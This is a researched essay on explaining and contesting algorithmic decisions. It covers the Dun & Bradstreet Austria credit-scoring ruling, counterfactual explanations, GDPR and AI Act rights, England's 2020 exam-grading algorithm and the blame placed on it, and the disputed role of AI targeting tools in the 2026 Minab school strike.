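Amsterdam could have shown an applicant exactly how many points each input added to their Smart Check score. A woman in Austria, known in court papers as CK, learned much less about her score. A mobile operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. She asked how the company had reached that result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), confirms that people have a right to an explanation of such decisions. Whether an explanation helps them overturn a wrong decision is a separate question.

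### An explanation that did not match the result

CK first went to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The company appealed, arguing that it had to protect a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the law. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand where her score came from.

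The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's account.

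The judges had good reason to want such a check. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but the assessment that decided her case rated her unable to pay €10 a month. She could not use an explanation of the first rating to contest the second.

### What the Court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand it. A company also cannot use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse.

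If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see. Austrian law generally denied people access when this would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that legal rights to an explanation usually don't require the explanation to be faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" do seem to require faithfulness. But the Court did not order companies to supply the list of scores the expert had wanted, so a person who doubts an explanation will usually need an authority or a judge to test it.

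The ruling creates a problem for a company that uses a neural network, since nobody can state the rule the network follows. But the Court also suggested that, for a score like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which the company can do without stating the rule.

### One refusal, four explanations

Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of telling an applicant that a loan "would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher". A program usually finds such statements by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that reverses the output. The search only requires running the model many times, so it works on an opaque model. Unlike a LIME explanation, the result is a claim about the model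 itself, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the changed data.

Suppose a phone company accepts customers who score at least 120 on this invented formula:

score = 60 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) + 15 × (years at present address) − 40 × (late payments on record) − 30 (if the customer is a woman)

A woman earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for three years and has one late payment on record. Her score is 120 + 45 − 40 − 30 = 95, so the company refuses her. Any one of these changes would have reversed the decision:

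| If she had | Score |
|---|---|
| earned €2,500 a month | 125 |
| lived at her address for five years | 125 |
| had no late payment on record | 135 |
| been a man | 125 |

All four explanations are correct. The first implies that she should look for a better-paid job, and the second that she should stay at her current address. If she moves to another city for a job that pays €2,500, she loses her three years at the old address and her score falls to 80. Each explanation changes one input and holds the others fixed, but in practice changing one often changes another. Nor can we decide which advice to give by choosing the smallest change, because there is no obvious way to compare €500 a month with two years at an address.

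The other two explanations are more useful for challenging the refusal. The late payment might belong to somebody else with the same name, and if she would have got the contract as a man, she can complain of discrimination. The expert in CK's case gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data the company might have used. Huang and Grote therefore distinguish recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, from contestability, which means having grounds to demand a review of the last one. The two usually need different counterfactuals, because people can rarely change the characteristics that a company is not allowed to consider.

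The Court did not specify which counterfactual a company has to give. The phone company could truthfully give the woman one about her income and leave out one about her sex. Requiring it to report every suspicious counterfactual would also be difficult. A model might reject someone who differed only in race or only in sex, but accept someone who differed in both, so the company would have to test combinations. With ten such characteristics, and one alternative for each, it would have to test 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations.

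### Who made the decision

The right to an explanation supports Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision they do not understand.

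Dun & Bradstreet calculated CK's score and the operator refused her, so each could have said that the other was responsible for explaining the refusal. The Court had dealt with this problem in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In the law firm Michalsons' summary of the ruling, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to do business with someone. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The Court left a German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed SCHUFA's scoring.

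The word "solely" still leaves a gap. In the UK, a revised version of these safeguards has applied since 5 February 2026. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the revised version does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influences the outcome. He looks instead to the Tameside duty, an older rule of British public law that requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. An official who signs a refusal but cannot find out why the system recommended it might breach that duty.

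EU lenders now face a broader rule. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a consumer credit directive that has applied since 20 November 2026 lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. The processing does not have to be the sole basis for the decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

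Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right. If an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk AI system, that person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A welfare office would have to give this explanation even if a member of staff made the final decision.

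The right covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, but not those for critical infrastructure. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the article therefore does not apply to credit scoring, which the consumer credit directive covers.

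It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The *EU AI Act* originally set it to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published a law that changed the timetable, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems under Annex III. But provisions that the EU did not postpone still took effect on 2 August, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

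Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main rules on high-risk systems, which were postponed, so it has probably applied since August. But a company could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply, so the right would cover nothing before December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

### Reasons in American law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders that refuse credit to state their specific main reasons, at least if the applicant asks. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The standard form includes reasons such as insufficient income, length of residence and late payments. Applicants can learn from such a list what counted against them, but not how much would have had to change for them to get the credit.

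In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from this duty. It withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, but the duty remains, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A Colorado law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027.

American courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered his COMPAS risk scores. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted its factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the answers and criminal record that went into the scores. But it ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports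 containing scores must carry warnings about their limits.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in force in Wisconsin, though it does not bind other states. Loomis got a warning that the method was secret, but under the European ruling a court or authority would have had to see the protected information and decide how much to show him.

### Why accuracy is not a reason

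Courts and government agencies had a duty to give reasons long before they used AI. In the United States, for example, a court must set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". Legal scholars who study that test have assumed that the decision-makers are human, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026). In *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues that public bodies that use AI must still defend their reasoning, though AI can make this harder. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits system, whose officials saw only a risk score.

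Accuracy alone does not meet this duty. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims on a model's advice, and 950 of the refusals are correct. The office can tell all 1,000 people that the model's refusals are right 95% of the time. That is true whether or not a person's own refusal was correct, so it gives the 50 people wrongly refused nothing to dispute. But anyone wrongly told that their savings are above the limit can disprove it with a bank statement.

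In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt argue that much of the literature confuses legitimacy, meaning whether an authority has the right to decide in this way, with qualities such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They look for better theories in political philosophy, which has grounded the state's legitimacy in consent, public reason or democratic authorisation.

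Human officials can misreport their reasons too, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. But an office that gives a reason commits itself to a claim, and it should reverse the decision if the claim is false. This safeguard works only if the stated reason decides the case. In *Reason Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) worries about chatbots that can simulate reasoning, and treats thinking as part of an official's duty. A language model could write a clear letter blaming the claimant's savings for a refusal that came from a risk score. The claimant could then disprove the stated reason and still get no money.

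Accuracy still matters, because an office can give reasons that people can contest and still be wrong much of the time, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. A public body therefore needs both accuracy and reasons, whereas a weather service can rely on its record of accurate forecasts because it doesn't owe anyone an explanation for them.

### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

Critics doubt that the new rights provide reasons of this kind. Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies on paper but the customer learns little of use. He wants lenders to justify a refusal instead of describing how the model reached it. Mizrahi makes a similar distinction between how a scientist got an idea and the grounds for believing it. The consumer credit directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a borrower's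 finances. Under a similar rule, the invented phone company would have to defend using a customer's sex or years at an address, which would be harder than reporting how they affected the score.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) raises a more technical objection. Suppose a company tells a rejected applicant that it would have accepted someone almost identical. Treating the two differently is sometimes justified, as when a lender accepts an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old. Even if both people should get the same decision, the model may have been wrong to accept the other one. The paper proves that such a conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case.

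They propose three better grounds for overturning a decision. The company may have used incorrect data, such as somebody else's late payment. It may have ignored decisive evidence, such as the dated drafts of a student whose work a program flagged as cheating. Or equally good models may give different results for the same person. Suppose a lender could have trained any of 100 equally good models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would accept her. If her data justify acceptance, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if they justify refusal, 30 are. Unless the lender has some reason to prefer its own model, there is therefore at least a 30% chance that its model is wrong about her. That figure would be much more useful to an applicant than learning that a higher income would have helped.

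These criticisms rest on mathematics and legal analysis rather than data on how many people contest decisions successfully. CK's case partly supports both sides. Her request showed that the company's account did not match the result that had led to the refusal of her contract, which a figure for average accuracy would not have shown. But the Court's judgment came more than five years after she won the ruling that the company owed her an explanation, and that ruling did not give her the phone contract.

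Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes on the model themselves, as do Freiesleben and colleagues. The woman in the invented example could remove the late payment or change her sex and see the new result, without depending on the company to choose the right counterfactual. Companies would probably object that this reveals their formulas. If the phone company returned a score each time, five well-chosen queries would be enough to work out its formula exactly. The company could reveal less by answering only yes or no, or by letting the data protection authority run the queries for her.

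## England's 2020 exam grades and the "mutant algorithm"

England's exam regulator published the formula it used to grade pupils in 2020, but the public still rejected the grades within days. The method was ordinary statistics, with no neural network, and it did roughly what ministers had asked for. The prime minister still blamed a "mutant algorithm". Opacity can't explain that, so the case is useful for asking what officials gain by blaming a system.

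### What ministers asked for

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. They included A-levels, which pupils take at about 18 and universities use to select students, and GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16. The regulator, Ofqual, had first advised holding exams with pupils spaced apart, and its chair later said Ofqual had warned that calculating grades was the "worst-case scenario", according to The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’: Government pushed forward with flawed A-level algorithm despite other options*.

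On 31 March Williamson formally directed Ofqual to go ahead. His requirements included a standardised approach across schools and a spread of grades similar to that of earlier years, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Research suggested that teachers rank pupils well but tend to predict grades that are too high. In 2020, teachers predicted an A or A* (the top grade) for 37.7% of A-level entries, compared with the 25.2% that received those grades in the 2019 exams. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. That is reasonable for any one pupil, but every year some pupils have a bad day, so the predictions were too high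 overall.

For most classes, Ofqual therefore used the teachers' rankings and ignored their grades.

### How the method worked

For each school, subject and grade, Ofqual predicted the share of pupils who would get at least that grade:

prediction = c + r × (q − p)

For A-levels, c is the share of the school's pupils who got at least that grade over the previous three years. The next two terms adjust for whether this year's class is stronger than earlier ones. Ofqual sorted pupils across the country into ten bands by their average GCSE result and counted how often pupils in each band went on to get each A-level grade. It used these rates to predict results for this year's class (q) and for the school's past pupils (p). Some pupils had no GCSE results on record, so Ofqual multiplied the adjustment by r, the share of pupils with GCSE results in this year's class or among past pupils, whichever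 is lower.

In a hypothetical example, a class has 20 pupils at a school where nobody has got an A* in the subject for three years. GCSE results are on record for 16 of the 20, and for a larger share of past pupils, so r is 0.8.

| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Expected of past pupils (p) | Expected of this class (q) | Prediction | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 3% | 5% | 1.6% | 0 |
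| A | 5% | 12% | 17% | 9% | 2 |
| B | 25% | 32% | 42% | 33% | 7 |
| C | 60% | 62% | 72% | 68% | 14 |
| D | 85% | 85% | 90% | 89% | 18 |
| E | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 20 |

The program then goes down the teachers' ranking. The first two pupils get an A, the next five a B, and so on. Suppose Maya is ranked first and her teachers predicted an A*. The class of 20 is due A* grades for 1.6% of its pupils, which is about a third of a pupil and rounds to none, so Maya gets an A. If 10% of the school's past pupils had got an A*, she would have got one too. Her mock exams and coursework count only if they influenced her teachers' ranking, and her GCSE results count only as part of the class's.

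Ofqual then turned each pupil's position into a notional mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and moved the grade boundaries to bring the national results into line with its predictions. Maya's mark works out at 588. An A* started at 600 before this adjustment, so she would get one only if the national boundary fell by at least 12 marks.

Ofqual made an exception for small classes, where past results are a poor guide. It took the harmonic mean of the number of pupils this year and the number in the past data, an average that stays low if either number is low. If the mean was below 5, pupils got the grades their teachers had given them. If it was above 15, they got the grades calculated by the statistical model. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual combined the two. For a class of 8 with 24 past pupils, the mean is 2/(1/8 + 1/24) = 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − 12)/(15 − 5), or 30%.

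### Who lost and who gained

The method lowered 39.1% of A-level grades, about 281,000, and raised about 2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, which can be enough for a pupil to lose a university place.

Pupils in small classes kept their teachers' generous predictions. Of the schools that entered pupils for Latin, 72% had classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades in full, and the share of A and A* grades in Latin was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In maths, the figures were 9% of schools and 0.4 points. The British Educational Research Association points out that small classes are more common in fee-paying schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and only 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

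Ofqual had expected small classes to benefit. It considered offsetting their generous grades by lowering everyone else's, but decided this would be unfair to pupils in larger classes. That decision seems right, although it left small classes with their advantage.

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) reported that school leavers chanted against the algorithm outside parliament, and that Williamson reversed the policy two days after insisting there would be "no change". After the reversal on 17 August, pupils received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

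### Who was to blame

On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a Leicestershire school that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm". PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020) reported that the head of a teaching union called the remark "brazen". Johnson had earlier said the grades would be "robust" and "dependable", according to The London Economic.

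Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, had already resigned, and the opposition Labour Party accused ministers of treating the regulator as a "fall guy", as PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson claims A-Level and GCSE results crisis* reported. The education department also announced that its most senior civil servant, Jonathan Slater, would stand down because Johnson wanted "fresh official leadership". The Canary described this as effectively a sacking. Williamson stayed in his post for another year.

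The algorithm followed its written rules, so it was not a "mutant" in the sense of a method that had turned into something nobody intended. Ofqual had told schools in advance that it would adjust teachers' grades using past results and pupils' earlier attainment. Ofqual can fairly be criticised for publishing the full details only on results day, too late for schools to try the formula on their own classes. But Johnson was scapegoating the algorithm, because he blamed it for an outcome it had caused only in part.

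Jonathan Everett blames choices made by people in power. The Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco* likewise blames humans, and calls treating the algorithm as an independent actor "too easy and completely wrong". The figures support much of this. Teachers had awarded about 72,500 more A and A* grades than the calculated results contained. Any method that kept national results close to those of earlier years, as Williamson had asked, would have had to remove at least that many. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that even a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, according to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair*.

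But Williamson's target only roughly determined how many pupils would lose a grade, and Ofqual's method determined which ones. The method could hardly predict exceptional results at a school with no record of them, much as some AI weather models underestimate heat beyond anything in their training data. Ofqual had checked whether its predictions were less accurate for schools with, for example, more girls or more poor pupils, and found very small effects. But a school's average can look right even if its best pupil has lost a grade and another pupil has gained one.

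Ofqual's test of accuracy was also too easy. It ran the method on 2019 data, leaving out the smallest classes, and in 51 of 55 A-level subjects more than 90% of the predictions were within one grade of the real result. But teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. As BERA points out, this made close agreement inevitable. The test also counted a prediction as accurate if it was one grade out, so Maya's A would have counted as a success even if she would have earned an A*.

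Ofqual replied that normal exams are uncertain too, since examiners often disagree about marks, and that its method was about as accurate as normal marking. A pupil who gets an unlucky exam mark can ask for a review of their script, but Maya had no script. Ofqual could have given her a complete and faithful explanation of her grade, unlike the one CK received about her credit score. It would have told her that nobody at her school had got an A* for three years and that her class's GCSE results were only slightly better than before. She could have checked every number, but nothing she said about her own work would have changed the result.

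Taylor accepted part of the blame. He said that Williamson had decided to use an algorithm, but that Ofqual was "ultimately responsible for the decisions that fall to us", according to Civil Service World's *A-Level row*.

### Whether blaming an algorithm works

Johnson's speech can't show whether blaming an algorithm works, because nobody knows how the public would have reacted if he had blamed Williamson or himself. Researchers can test part of the question by giving people different versions of the same story.

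In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, a 2024 article in Business and Politics, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy used a story about a judge to study blame. The judge puts a repeat drunk driver on probation, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, the judge gets advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows advice to grant probation or rejects advice to imprison the driver. About 2,800 Americans each read one version and rated how much they blamed the judge.

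People blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm gave advice than when the judge decided alone, by about 9% of the scale if the judge followed the algorithm and 6% if the judge rejected it. Many legal scholars would expect the judge to get less blame for following the algorithm and more for rejecting it. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as the algorithm's advice. People did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

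These effects are small, and a second study of 1,423 people found no statistically significant difference between a judge who used the algorithm and one who decided alone. The second study did suggest why following advice might not protect an official. People who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied on their own judgement, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust.

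Other experiments have found that using an algorithm does shield people and companies from blame. In 2022 Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported that people were less outraged by sex discrimination in hiring when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. Participants also attributed less prejudice to the algorithm than to the person. In a laboratory experiment published the same year, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to another person.

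These results may be compatible. The judge made the final decision in every version of the story, whereas in the other experiments the machine did. People may blame officials less for handing a decision to a machine than for following its bad advice. If so, Ofqual's method offered ministers more protection than a judge gets from a risk score, since nobody reviewed each pupil's grade before it went out. None of these experiments tested what happens when an official praises a system and then turns against it, as Johnson did.

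Officials may also act as if algorithms protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less if the defendant reoffends when they have followed such a recommendation. If so, this belief could change who goes to jail even if voters would blame the judge just as much.

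### What public blame can reveal

Pupils blamed the algorithm before Johnson did. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but argue that institutions should treat public blame as evidence of what went wrong. They would therefore not dismiss the pupils' reaction as scapegoating.

They distinguish three kinds of blame. People may blame a system because they don't understand it, which suggests that its makers should explain it better. They may complain that it overruled them or left them unable to intervene, in which case they need more control over it. Or they may condemn the outcome as wrong, and then the institution has to reconsider what it uses the system for.

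The complaints in England were mostly of the second and third kinds. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism published a mock exam instruction in which pupils' answers would be "scored partly according to where you live". Its writer understood the method fairly well and still objected to it. More explanation would therefore have done little good. A minister who had listened to the complaint would have reconsidered the target or the use of schools' past results.

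Killoran and Park made their proposal in an opinion article, and they haven't shown that sorting complaints this way leads investigators to the right cause. It also matters who assigns the blame. Pupils had no reason to protect Williamson or Ofqual, but Johnson had an obvious interest in blaming something other than his government.

Their main example is a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm used by the American insurer UnitedHealth. In 2023 the families of patients who had died alleged that the company used it to refuse post-hospital care that doctors had approved. According to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth knew that the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still going on in April 2026.

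The 90% is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, so it may not hold for refusals that nobody appealed. If 100 of 10,000 refused patients appealed and 90 won, nobody would know how many of the other 9,900 refusals were wrong. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, although some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal.

The company's defence raises the separate question of whether the reviewers really made the decisions. A court could examine how often their decisions differed from the tool's predictions, and why. It would need the records, which are much harder to get when they are military secrets.

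## The Minab school strike and the dispute over what AI did

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during morning lessons. Most of the dead were children. At first, critics blamed Claude, and in March officials blamed old data and human error. By September, people involved in a Pentagon inquiry were again blaming AI, but as one of several causes. The Pentagon has not published that inquiry, so outsiders still can't tell how much AI contributed.

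### What is established

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, and that a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials in March for the highest figure.

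The school building once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Later images show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, and the UN mission concluded that a US strike hit the school. President Trump at first said Iran had done it. In July the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that his administration had not yet directly accepted blame.

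Sources disagree even on the number of missiles. The UN mission counted two, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, counts three. By its account, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first impact, and the second missile hit that room.

### From Claude to old data

The early public claim was that Claude had chosen the school as a target. Albergotti (2026) recalls in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, that critics had recently read about the US military's use of Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. An incident page on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed Claude as the reported cause. AI had written the page, which repeated others' reports and added no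 evidence.

Nobody has published evidence that Claude selected the school, and accounts of what it did in the war differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) say in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Albergotti says Claude's job there was to scan and summarise documents. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, though even if that is right, it doesn't show that the school was one of them.

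On 11 March the New York Times reported the preliminary findings of a military investigation, citing anonymous officials and others familiar with it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had given Central Command data that still labeled the building as military. Central Command officers used the outdated data to create coordinates. Officers are supposed to update old data with images from another agency, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so. They had looked at whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked about AI.

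A week later, Albergotti's sources gave a similar but more detailed account. The base was a fixed site, so analysts had probably put it on a list that the US has compiled over decades. In the last day or two before the strike, people would have rechecked the targets. If something seemed odd, they could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody could tell Albergotti whether they had requested one.

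Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school. That may be true of an AI system with internet access, but it is little evidence about the systems Central Command was using. The March reports give good reason to think that the error began in a database and not in a chatbot. But they treated human error and AI error as alternatives, when a person can enter a wrong label and software can then pass it on. Just Security raised this possibility, writing that if Maven took in old labels without checking them, it did not create the error but may have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

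### The system around the chatbot

A Guardian article argued that attention to Claude had hidden the wider targeting system, Maven. Most of Maven is not a chatbot. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes weapons and routes. Albergotti reports that it can suggest targets and help staff rank them.

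The evidence that Claude did not choose the target is much better than the evidence that AI had no role. Even if Claude did not choose the school, it would still be unclear whether Maven had recommended it and whether anyone would have looked at it more carefully without AI.

Maven's speed could lead to more mistaken strikes even if the system worked as designed. Suppose one record in 500 wrongly labels a civilian building as military, and nobody rechecks the records. A list of 100 targets then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such building, and a list of 1,000 has an 86% chance. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Software that helps staff prepare longer lists will therefore lead to more of these mistakes unless the number of people checking grows too. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his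 experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that using AI to copy existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

### The note from 2019

The next major report made the failure look less like simple carelessness. According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

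That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

This partly contradicts Albergotti's account that analysts had missed the school or failed to add it to the database, because at least one analyst had seen that something was different. It also complicates the case for more AI. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine. Such a check would probably have caught this error. But a language model connected only to the official database would have had no more access to the 2019 note than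 the officers did.

US forces had one more chance to catch the error through vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command vetted the target.

### What Bloomberg's sources said

Bloomberg published its investigation on 18 September, citing officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review. The officials said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US had hit the school, and described several preventable failures, including overreliance on AI (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*).

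As EconoTimes summarises the account, military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

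This is better evidence about Maven than the March reports, because the sources had taken part in the review and had more months to learn what happened. They were still anonymous, and nobody outside can check what they said against the review. Their account fits most of what officials said in March, since the wrong label came before Maven's recommendation. It is harder to reconcile with the officials' early view that new technology was unlikely to be responsible, unless the officials meant only that the technology had not created the wrong label.

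"Overreliance" also implies a comparison with what the staff would have done without Maven, and they might have struck the school anyway. The US made a targeting mistake without an AI recommendation in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

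### The unpublished inquiry

Pressure to publish the findings began well before Bloomberg's report. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review related to the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

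On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a human had made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, not describing findings. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still released nothing when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

The evidence so far therefore supports the conclusion that the US struck the school, and strongly suggests that an outdated label helped cause the strike. The claim that Maven recommended the site comes from anonymous officials. The further claim that the US would not have struck the school without that recommendation is an inference and could be wrong.

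### Records that would settle the question

Under US doctrine, developing a target includes confirming that it is currently a lawful military objective, even if a database once listed it as one. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency shares this duty with Central Command's targeting officers and lawyers and the commander who approves the strike. If they all relied on the same label, their approvals would amount to a single check made years earlier. An inquiry would need to establish what information each of them had.

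| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The site's history in the target database | When anyone last checked the label, and against which images |
| Maven's logs | Whether Maven added the site to the list or only moved it up, and whether it displayed the age of the data |
| Claude's inputs and outputs | Whether Claude handled any information about the site |
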